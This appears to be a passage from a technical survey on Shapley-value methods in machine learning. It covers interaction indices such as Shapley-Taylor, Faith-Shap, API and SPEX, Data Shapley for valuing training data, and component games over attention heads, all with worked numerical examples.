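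$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

With three players, both weights are 1/2, so AB gets (−10 − 16)/2 = −13, while AC and BC get 3 each. The extra condition, a recursive axiom, requires a pair's score to equal the change in one player's score when the other goes from always absent to always present. The Celsius reading's Shapley value is 13 when the Fahrenheit reading is always absent and 0 when it is always present, a change of −13. Single players keep their ordinary Shapley values, which add up to 16, so the index violates efficiency once it includes scores for pairs.

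*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2020) defines an index that keeps efficiency and resembles a truncated Taylor series. If the index scores groups of at most two players, each single player gets only its own dividend. Each pair gets its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every larger group that contains it. In the patient game, the dividend of −6 for ABC gives −2 to each pair, so AB gets −10 − 2 = −12, and AC and BC get 6 − 2 = 4 each.

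Faith-Shap replaces the extra axiom with a fitting criterion. It adds a term for each pair of players to KernelSHAP's regression, keeps the same weights, and fits the scores that best predict the coalitions' values.

| Index | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 6 | 6 | 4 | −13 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 10 | 10 | 0 | −12 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
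| Faith-Shap | 11 | 11 | 1 | −13 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

The Shapley values alone predict v with a total squared error of 124 over the six intermediate coalitions. Shapley-Taylor reduces this error to 12 and Faith-Shap to 6. Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index give the same pair scores here because there are only three players.

Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor for ignoring how single players perform in larger groups. In one of their examples, a task needs at least two of 11 people. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts 0.2 through poor cooperation. A team of five produces 3, but one person alone produces nothing, as do all 11 together. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of zero. Faith-Shap gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 that define the game.

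But Faith-Shap's scores depend on the maximum group size. In the patient game, the Celsius reading gets 6 when only single players receive scores, 11 when pairs do too, and 10 when the group of all three also does.

### Dropping negative interactions

Another approach keeps one score per player but changes how interactions count towards it. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) shows that a player's Shapley value is its stand-alone worth plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the other players. The Celsius reading's score is its stand-alone 10 points, minus 6 for its interactions with the Fahrenheit reading, plus 2 for those with heart rate.

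Chang and colleagues argue that such losses undervalue important features. Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), leaves out negative interactions. In the patient game it gives (12, 12, 4), which adds up to 28 instead of 16. A game is *convex* if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Convex games have no negative interactions, so API equals the Shapley value for them.

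In one example, there are two groups of four players, and each group is worth as much as its best member. The members of one group are worth 1, 1, 1 and 4, and those of the other are worth 6, 6, 6 and 7. The Shapley value gives 3.25 to the player worth 4 but only 2.5 to the player worth 7. API gives them 4 and 7.

This is an improvement if the question is what each player can do alone, which is how API ranks the two players. The Shapley value ranks them by how hard they are to replace. Removing the player worth 7 lowers the total by only 1, because a player worth 6 takes its place, while removing the player worth 4 lowers it by 3.

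API also makes duplicate features a bigger problem. Adding the second temperature reading lowers temperature's total Shapley value from 13 to 12 but raises its API total from 13 to 24.

Negative interactions can also arise without redundancy. If a sentiment model scores "good" at 5, "not" at 0 and "not good" at −5, the Shapley value gives "not" −5 and "good" 0. API discards the interaction of −10 and gives "not" 0 and "good" 5, so its scores suggest a positive review. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping negative interactions can misrepresent a feature's influence when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

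The researchers tested an approximate version of API on two image classifiers and a BERT model that classifies film reviews. In a review containing "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", API highlighted the whole phrase, while estimated Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be". On images, API concentrated credit on features such as a red panda's eyes and nose. API's explanations look more sensible, but KernelSHAP sometimes did better when the researchers measured how adding or removing image patches changed the output.

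### Finding interactions among many players

A prompt with 64 sentences has 2,016 pairs of sentences and more than eight million groups of up to five, so scoring every group quickly becomes impractical. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a small number of important interactions and assumes *sparsity*, meaning that the rest are close to zero.

SPEX writes the game as a Fourier series with one term for each group of players. A term changes sign whenever a member of its group joins or leaves the coalition, and its coefficient measures how much the group matters. Standard formulas convert the coefficients into dividends, Shapley values or any of the indices above. SPEX doesn't search for dividends directly because computing each one involves adding and subtracting many coalition values, which can amplify noise.

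The program chooses coalitions that combine the unknown coefficients into a few hundred sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. To find which group of players that coefficient belongs to, the program repeats the measurements with certain players switched in or out. The sum changes sign if an odd number of the switched players belong to the group. The pattern of sign changes identifies the group's members, and an error-correcting code corrects some errors caused by noise. The program then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums that include it and searches again.

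The next table shows how well the resulting formula predicts the model's output when random parts of the input are missing. R² is the share of the output's variation that the formula predicts. The table compares the formula with the best first-order method, which uses one score per player.

| Task and players | Model calls | Interactions kept | R², SPEX | R², first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
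| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions about a passage, 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SPEX was more accurate in every row, but on the longer inputs it left 29% to 45% of the variation unexplained. With 14 or fewer players, it also makes more calls than there are coalitions, so an exact calculation takes fewer calls. SHAP's R² was often negative, partly because Shapley values are not designed to predict the output when about half the input is missing. The models were small, with DistilBERT used for the reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model for the questions.

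With *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model calls about tenfold. They noticed that large interactions tend to be *hierarchical*, meaning that if a group matters, so do most of the smaller groups formed by removing one member. Boosted decision trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on random coalitions and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. For 64 players, the largest budget the team tested comes to 3,072 calls, compared with 27,648 for SPEX. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15–25% better than a first-order lasso regression, but in simulations the trees did poorly when large groups mattered and their subgroups didn't.

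A newer method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction indices from the trees much faster. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested it on 54 datasets in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It was generally more accurate than ProxySPEX and, with large budgets, than a version of KernelSHAP that scores interactions. It also works with more than 1,000 players. It can correct the trees' errors by sampling, as Witter and colleagues did for Shapley values, but for interactions the correction can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players.

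All these methods depend on sparsity. According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), sparsity is likely when the model has no interactions above a certain size, its output rises on average as more of the input appears, and the output doesn't fall too sharply when parts are missing. In twelve pairings of a language model with a dataset, most interactions were close to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern.

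*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs with very little error. That test covers every coalition, so it is feasible only with few players. With ten players, 3% of all groups is about 30, but with 64 it is more than 10¹⁷. The R² scores from SPEX are better evidence about long prompts, and show that a short list of interactions captures much, but not all, of the model's behaviour.

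### Trials on attention heads and training images

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which move information between positions in the text. The players were the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, and v(S) was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with the outputs of the players outside S set to zero. Measuring 5,000 coalitions took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

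The researchers then used the results to choose which heads to remove. On the 111 remaining questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by lasso regression or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions mattered more in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. The test covered only one school subject. Each question changes the accuracy by almost one percentage point, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

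Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to training data, treating each of the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set as a player. They used results from 300,000 models that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of the images. For 60 test images, they searched for training images that were redundant or that helped only in combination. Many of the redundant images looked alike, as expected. But the evidence comes mainly from looking at the images, and Butler and colleagues say that their measure doesn't perfectly isolate synergy. They didn't retrain models without the selected groups to test the predicted effects.

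### Are the lists too long to read?

The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to understand than single scores. The number of interactions is not the main reason. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX kept 82 interactions on average, while a first-order method can give every word a score. For inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, it kept 73, about as many as there are sentences.

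Interpreting each entry is harder. A Fourier coefficient depends on whether an odd or even number of players is present, which is rarely how people think about a prompt. Dividends are easier to interpret, but one five-player Fourier coefficient can contribute to 31 of them. Redundancy makes the list even longer. If the patient model had ten copies of the temperature reading, all 1,023 groups of copies would have a dividend of 10 or −10, only because any one reading is enough. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* also uses OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member of a group is present, so a single OR interaction would describe all ten copies.

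A long list of interactions can still be useful if its largest entries suggest a test. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with synonyms had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. To confirm that the combination was responsible, they would also need to test replacing only "pulling" and "lever".

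Some uses don't require anyone to read the list. A program can search the fitted formula for the set of words whose removal would change the output most, then check the answer by running the model. For human readers, an analyst can show the Shapley values with the few largest interactions and report the R² of that shortened list. In the patient game, adding AB's score of −13 is enough to show that the two temperature readings are redundant.

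Before searching for interactions, an analyst can compare each player's stand-alone contribution with its leave-one-out score. The two are equal when there are no interactions, but in the patient game they differ for all three features. The comparison takes only 130 calls for 64 players. A large gap shows which players to investigate, but equal values don't rule out interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel.

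## How are Shapley values used to value training data?

The Shapley value can also divide credit among a model's training examples. Each example is a player, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on S, measured on separate test data. A player can also be a larger unit, such as all the patient records from one hospital.

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) called these scores *Data Shapley* and proposed using them to find harmful examples and decide what data to collect next. They did not recommend paying people exactly in proportion to their scores, because the scores leave out considerations such as privacy.

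They argue for the Shapley value from the null-player, symmetry and linearity axioms, which they say only the Shapley value and its rescaled versions satisfy. But leave-one-out also satisfies all three. The efficiency axiom rules out leave-one-out, and several later methods for valuing data drop that axiom.

### Truncated sampling

Every call to v trains a model, so Ghorbani and Zou adapted permutation sampling to make fewer calls. Their algorithm, *Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley*, adds the examples in a random order and retrains the model after each one. Once the model's score is within a chosen tolerance of the full dataset's score, the algorithm stops training and gives the remaining examples a contribution of zero for that order.

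The tolerance comes from resampling the test set to see how much the full model's score varies by chance. Differences smaller than this variation are mostly noise, and one more example rarely changes a model already trained on many.

Going through 100 full orders of 1,000 examples takes 100,000 training runs. Stopping a quarter of the way through each order reduces this to 25,000. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests, the resulting rankings had a correlation of about 0.8 with those from full orders. On datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly, the algorithm's scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true values.

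Ghorbani and Zou also describe a faster version for models trained by gradient descent. It goes through the data once, updates the model on one example at a time, and credits each example with the resulting change in performance. The correlation between its scores and those of the main algorithm ranged from 0.57 to 0.97.

### An exact shortcut for nearest neighbours

A *K-nearest-neighbour* classifier labels a new case by a vote among the K training examples closest to it, so it needs no training runs. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for this model. For a single test case, v(S) is the number of its K nearest neighbours in S with the correct label, divided by K.

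The algorithm compares pairs of examples that are adjacent in order of distance from the test case. If a coalition contains neither example and at least K of its members are closer to the test case, neither example would get a vote if added, so both contribute zero. If fewer than K members are closer, either example would get a vote and would displace the same neighbour, if any. Their contributions then differ only if one has the correct label and the other doesn't.

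Number the N examples from nearest to farthest, and let c be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. If N is at least K, the farthest example gets c/N, and the others follow one after another:

$$\phi_k=\phi_{k+1}+\frac{c_k-c_{k+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,k)}{k}$$

The last fraction is the probability, under the Shapley value's weights, that fewer than K closer examples are present. Suppose K = 1 and the three training examples, from nearest to farthest, have correct, wrong and correct labels. The farthest gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The scores add up to 1 because the full dataset classifies the test case correctly.

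Sorting the examples takes most of the time, so the running time for each test case is proportional to N log N. Because Shapley values are linear, each example's overall score is the average of its scores over all test cases. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million examples. If closer neighbours get more weight in the vote, the exact calculation takes time proportional to N to the power K.

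The value function is flawed when S has fewer than K members. A single correctly labelled example is worth only 1/K, even though a classifier that uses it alone would be right. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) replaces this function with one that better reflects the classifier's performance. The new scores take no longer to calculate and were better at finding mislabelled examples on most datasets.

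*Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) notes that recent studies recommend the unweighted nearest-neighbour method as the most practical one for large datasets. But its scores may be a poor substitute for those computed with another model. Ghorbani and Zou used three kinds of model to value the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten types of cancer. The rank correlation between the nearest-neighbour and logistic regression scores averaged 0.32, and for one cancer it was −0.17.

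### Noisy training and semivalues

Neural networks start from random weights and see their training examples in random order, so training twice on the same data gives two different scores. Wang and Jia (2022) measured the effect in *Data Banzhaf* by valuing 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the rankings were almost unrelated. Averaging many training runs for each coalition would reduce the noise but multiply the computation.

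Another option is to weight the marginal contributions differently. A *semivalue* averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of each size, then takes a weighted average over the sizes:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}w_s\,\bar{\Delta}_i(s),\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} w_s=1$$

Here Δ̄ᵢ(s) is player i's average contribution to coalitions of size s, and no weight is negative. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight. The *Banzhaf value*, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives every coalition the same weight, so most of the weight goes to middle sizes, which have the most coalitions. *Beta Shapley*, which Yongchan Kwon and James Zou introduced in 2021, has two parameters that can shift weight towards small or large coalitions.

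In the patient game, the Celsius reading (A) contributes an average of 10 to coalitions of size 0, 8 to those of size 1 and 0 to the one of size 2. Heart rate (C) contributes 0, 6 and 6, respectively.

| Rule | Weights on sizes 0, 1, 2 | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone worth | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2 | 19.6 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
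| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The Banzhaf values add up to 17.5, although there are only 16 points to divide. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a three-player group a quarter of the group's dividend, so it counts only three quarters of the −6 that belongs to all three features, and the total comes out 1.5 too high. A score of 6.5 therefore can't be read as 6.5 of the 16 points. Multiplying all the scores by 16/17.5 would make them add up to 16 without changing the ranking, but the rescaled rule would no longer be linear, because each game needs its own factor.

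How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone looking for bad data needs only a ranking. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) says that Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value are designed for ranking and selecting data, and that the Shapley value is the important one for fair compensation.

Beta Shapley gives more weight to small coalitions because an example's contribution to them is more likely to be large enough to measure. Adding one example to a large dataset usually changes the trained model very little, so noise can easily hide the example's contribution.

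### Why Banzhaf rankings withstand noise

A semivalue ranks examples i and j by comparing v(S with i) with v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither, then adding up the weighted differences. With 20 examples, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/19 to the comparison in which S is empty, but 1/923,780 to each comparison in which S has nine members. An error in the score of a model trained on one example therefore changes the difference between the two examples' values 48,620 times as much as an equal error in the score of a model trained on ten. The Banzhaf value gives every comparison the same weight, 1/262,144.

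Wang and Jia measure robustness by a *safety margin*. They consider pairs of data points in which i is better than j by at least a certain amount, on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest overall error in the coalitions' values that could reverse the ranking of such a pair. When coalitions are weighted unequally, a small error in a heavily weighted one can be enough. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, and Wang and Jia prove that it has the largest safety margin of all semivalues.

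The argument covers worst-case errors, but equal weights also help with ordinary noise. If each coalition's value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two of the 20 scores has noise with a standard deviation of 0.011 for the Shapley value and 0.0003 for the Banzhaf value. These figures apply when a program evaluates every coalition. Sampling would add further error to both.

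The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. It equals the average worth of the coalitions that contain a player minus the average worth of those that don't. For heart rate, this is 12 − 7.5 = 4.5. A program can train a model on a random subset that includes each example with probability 1/2, then use the result to update every example's estimate. Wang and Jia show that no other semivalue used to value data lets samples be reused as efficiently.

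However, the Banzhaf value mostly measures what an example adds to about half of the data, so redundant examples get very little credit. With 1,000 examples, more than 99% of the weight is on coalitions of 450 to 550 examples. If any one of ten identical examples is enough to raise a model's score by 1, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/10 and the Banzhaf value gives each 1/512, so the Banzhaf value would be a poor basis for paying the ten people who supplied them.

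The choice of performance measure, like training noise, can change how training examples are ranked. An analyst could reasonably measure a classifier's performance in several ways, and an example that helps to detect a rare disease may improve one measure and worsen another. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tests how far the choice of measure can shift before a given number of pairs of examples swap places in the ranking. The Banzhaf value gave more stable rankings than the Shapley value and Beta Shapley on practically every dataset, because its scores under different measures were nearly proportional to one another. A stable ranking can still be wrong if none of the measures reflects what the model is for.

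### Credit within a single training run

Retraining a large neural network thousands of times is impractical. Retraining also measures the data's value to the learning procedure in general, whereas a developer may want to know which examples influenced one particular model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduces *In-Run Data Shapley*, which defines a separate game for each step of a single training run.

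At each step of stochastic gradient descent, the training program takes a small batch of examples and calculates a *gradient* for each, which shows how the example's loss depends on the model's weights. It then subtracts the sum of the gradients, multiplied by a learning rate η, from the weights. In the game for that step, the players are the examples in the batch, and v(S) is how much the loss on validation data would fall if the update used only the examples in S. An example's final score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps. If the program calculates these values exactly, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in validation loss over the run.

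A batch can still have far too many coalitions, so the method uses an approximation that is accurate for small steps. Let g_z be the gradient of example z, g_val the gradient of the validation loss, and H the matrix of the validation loss's second derivatives. For a batch B, the first-order approximation is the first term below, and the second-order approximation uses both terms:

$$\phi_z\approx\eta\,g_z\cdot g_{\mathrm{val}}-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H\sum_{j\in B}g_j$$

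An example gets positive first-order credit if its update moves the weights in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The second term accounts for interactions within the batch.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, currently 1, and its validation loss is w²/2. The batch contains two identical examples, each with a gradient of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. One example alone would move w to 0.5 and lower the loss by 0.375. Both together would move it to 0 and lower the loss by 0.5, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. The first-order formula gives each example 0.5, twice the correct amount, because it ignores the overlap between them. The second-order formula gives exactly 0.25.

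The first-order version needs only the validation gradient and one dot product per example at each step. In a network's linear layers, the program can calculate these dot products from values that training already computes, without storing a separate gradient for every example. The second-order version also needs calculations with H, but never has to construct the full matrix.

*Influence functions*, an older method, start from the finished model instead. They use gradients at the final parameters and the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives to estimate how the model's loss would change if one example had slightly more weight or were missing. They therefore approximate leave-one-out, and their derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. In-Run Data Shapley needs no inverse matrix and follows the steps that training took.

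In the first-order version, though, the approximated game has no interactions, so the Shapley value gives the same scores as every other semivalue, including leave-one-out. These scores closely resemble those from TracIn, an earlier method that adds up the same kind of dot products at saved points during training.

In-Run scores also don't predict what would happen if someone trained on only part of the data, because every step starts from weights that the whole dataset produced. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the validation data must be available before training starts, so a developer who notices an unexpected behaviour afterwards can't use the existing scores to trace it. The original method works only with stochastic gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend directly to Adam,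 a popular alternative that rescales each update using earlier gradients.

### Preference data for language models

Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of responses, training them to prefer the better one. The pairs usually come from several sources, which can be the players. With nine sources, there are 511 non-empty coalitions, and the obvious approach is to fine-tune a separate model for each.

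In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) needed only nine fine-tuned models, one per source. They considered methods such as direct preference optimisation, which adjust the probability of each response relative to a starting model. If a model trains on one source after another and each stage reaches its exact optimum, the adjustments add up. Suppose one source raises a response's log-probability relative to an alternative by 1.0, and a second lowers it by 0.4. Training on both, in either order, should then raise it by 0.6.

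Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the researchers compared these predictions with models they fine-tuned on three, six or nine sources. For all four base models they tested, the errors were at most twice the usual difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

To calculate Shapley values, they used the predicted log-probabilities to choose each prompt's response from a fixed list. A coalition's worth was the chosen responses' average score from a *reward model*, which rates the quality of responses. The Shapley values were broadly consistent across three reward models, and several sources had values close to zero.

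The prediction errors make it hard to rank sources with values near zero. The results apply only to training on one source after another, but developers often mix their sources. The method can't generate new text for a coalition because it predicts only the relative probabilities of complete responses.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, consider a company that wants to pay its data providers for each prediction. Here v(S) is the confidence of a model trained on S in that prediction. They train a neural network to estimate the Shapley values for new cases without retraining, much as FastSHAP does for input features. Training this network still requires many smaller models, so the researchers group examples to reduce the work. With 100 examples in ten equal groups, the game for each example has 19 players instead of 100: the example itself, the nine others in its group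 and the nine other groups. They tested the method on image datasets, so its usefulness for generated text is unproven.

### What happens with thousands of contributors?

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, derive a simple approximation for games with many data owners. Suppose there are I owners, with n̄ examples each on average, and that owner i has nᵢ examples. Then

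$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{I-1}\right)$$

The number cᵢ measures how owner i's data differs from typical data in directions that affect performance. When owner i joins a coalition of k other owners, the pooled data changes by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k. The Shapley value averages over all coalition sizes, which produces the sum of fractions.

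When the number of owners increases from 100 to 10,000, the Shapley value of an owner whose data stays the same becomes about 53 times smaller. With 10,000 owners, half of the approximate value comes from coalitions of 75 or fewer owners. An owner's payment can therefore depend heavily on how useful its data would be to a small group of owners, even if nobody intends to train a model on so little data.

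The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/I, only slightly faster than the value, so the relative error falls very gradually. The theorem also assumes that performance depends only on the data's distribution and changes smoothly with it. Under that assumption, doubling the amount of data without changing its distribution adds no value, although in practice larger datasets usually produce better models.

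### When does selection beat random choice?

A common use of Data Shapley is to keep the highest-scoring examples and discard the rest. In an early experiment, Ghorbani and Zou trained a skin-lesion classifier on 1,155 images from Google searches and scored each image by how much it helped the classifier on expert-labelled photographs. Discarding images with negative scores and giving more weight to those with high scores raised accuracy on other expert-labelled photographs from 29.6% to 37.8%. Removing examples in order of their scores and measuring how performance changes has since become a standard test. Researchers have also applied it to least-core allocations, including one chosen by entropy.

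Other studies found that selecting data by Shapley value was no better than choosing at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Suppose someone must use only the Shapley values to decide which of two sets of examples would train the better model. If the game can take any form, no decision rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The same limit applies to leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value.

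An adapted version of their example shows the difficulty. Three contributors supply training data, and the test cases come equally from three hospitals. A model classifies a hospital's cases correctly if its training data includes records from that hospital.

| | Contributors 1 and 2 have records from | Contributor 3 has records from | v(1 and 2) | v(1 and 3) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
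| First game | One hospital each (A and B) | Hospital C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 each |
| Second game | Both A and B | Hospital C | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 each |

In the second game, a buyer who can afford only two contributors should not choose both 1 and 2, but the Shapley values do not show this.

Selection does work if replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues prove that if k of the examples are good in this sense, the k with the highest Shapley values form the best set of that size. Mislabelled data often comes close to meeting this condition, which may be why selection helped with the images from Google.

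They tested this with logistic regression on several datasets, comparing each selection with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On the original data, Shapley selection was only slightly better than the average random subset, or worse, and far below the best one. After they flipped many of the labels, it matched or beat the best random subset. In both cases, Shapley selection had an advantage because they measured performance on the same validation data they had used to calculate the scores. Its good results may therefore be somewhat optimistic, and its poor results are more convincing.

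Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failures to giving each example one overall score. They found two examples with the same score, 0.0036, that helped with largely different validation cases. The correlation between the two examples' scores on individual cases was only 0.18. Choosing the examples with the highest overall scores can therefore select many that help with the same cases.

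Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation case. This requires no extra training, because a program that measures accuracy already checks each case. NASH then adds examples one at a time, choosing the one that most increases

$$\sum_{v}-e^{-\lambda x_v}$$

Here x_v is the total score of the selected examples on validation case v, and λ is an adjustable constant. The formula has diminishing returns, so an example adds little by helping with cases that the selection already covers.

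In the second hospital game, contributors 1 and 2 each score 1/2 on hospital A's cases, 1/2 on B's and 0 on C's, while contributor 3 scores 0, 0 and 1. With λ = 1, choosing contributors 1 and 2 gives −1.74, and choosing 1 and 3 gives −1.58. The pair 1 and 3, which covers every hospital, therefore ranks higher under NASH.

The justification for NASH assumes that a training example never helps with a validation case in one coalition and harms it in another. In a check on one dataset, this assumption failed for at most 0.16% of any training example's marginal contributions. Once the Shapley values were available, the selection step took about 53 seconds to choose 10,000 of 20,000 examples, using 5,000 validation cases.

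Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small tabular datasets, with 200 training examples and 500 sampled orders for logistic regression. They also fine-tuned BERT and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text datasets with up to 25,000 examples, using a fast approximation of fine-tuning to calculate the Shapley values. In the main experiments, NASH beat both random choice and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. Data Shapley sometimes did better than random choice and sometimes worse. Its advantage over random choice grew as the researchers flipped more of the labels, up to 30%, but NASH remained ahead.

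The comparison used validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to maximise, so the gains on new data could be smaller. NASH did better with the Shapley value than with most other semivalues. Versions of Beta Shapley that give more weight to small coalitions did well when the selection was small, while those that give more weight to large coalitions did poorly at almost every selection size.

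## How are Shapley values applied to neurons, attention heads and circuits?

The players can also be parts of the model itself, such as neurons, image filters or attention heads. In a *component game*, the input stays the same, and v(S) measures how well the model performs when only the components in S work normally. Researchers use these games to find which parts produce a behaviour, or to decide which parts they can delete.

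### What replaces an absent component

A network can't run with a gap in it, so the analyst has to supply an output for each absent component. Let M be a measure of performance, such as how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of a wrong one, and let h̃ be the replacement outputs. Then

$$v(S)=M\left(f\left(x_{[\bar S\leftarrow\tilde h]}\right)\right)$$

The usual replacements for a component's output are zero, its average over a dataset, and its value on a different input, called the *counterfactual*. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to M on this prompt, 4 on an average prompt and −1 on the counterfactual prompt, and replacing its output doesn't change what any other component adds.

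| Replacement | Drop in M | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | Everything the head adds |
| Average output | 1 | What the head adds on this prompt beyond its usual output |
| Counterfactual output | 6 | What the head adds because this prompt differs from the other one |

The counterfactual plays the same role as the fixed baseline in a game whose players are input features. If the two prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", a head that detects only that the prompt is about a capital has the same output on both. Replacing its output on one prompt with its output on the other changes nothing, although setting it to zero might make the model's answer wrong.

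Replacement outputs can also be unrealistic. *IBCircuit* (2026) argues that they often fall outside the range of activations the model would plausibly produce. Interventional scores have the same problem with impossible inputs. Component games have a further complication because a present component, unlike a present input feature, doesn't have a fixed value. It calculates its output from the inputs it receives, so that output depends on which earlier components are absent.

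### Ablation, patching and backup heads

*Ablation* removes a component, while *activation patching* replaces its activation with one from another run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the importance of a set of components as the drop in M after patching them. For a single component, this is leave-one-out. Researchers can also start from the counterfactual run and restore one component's original activation, which measures its stand-alone contribution. The Shapley value averages over these two cases and the intermediate ones, in which only some of the other components are patched.

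Suppose the players in the patient game are attention heads. A and B carry the same information, so either can replace the other. Someone who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both eliminates all 16 points. Someone who restores one head at a time would miss C instead. Shapley values assign credit to all three heads.

Researchers have found this kind of backup in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "Name Mover" heads copy that name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when all three are ablated, other heads that previously had little effect begin to contribute to the right answer. Two more heads, which normally make the name less likely, also change their contributions and account for 39% of the recovery.

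McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when one attention layer is removed, another can compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect but sometimes overcorrected, and the amount restored varied greatly between prompts.

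Shapley values give credit to backup components but don't distinguish them from the components that normally produce the output. If a main attention head and its backup can each supply 10 points, and together they also supply 10, each gets 5, even though the main head may have supplied all 10 in the undamaged model. The scores describe what the heads do across many damaged versions of the model, so explaining one normal run also requires measuring each head's direct contribution to the output in that run.

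### Neuron Shapley

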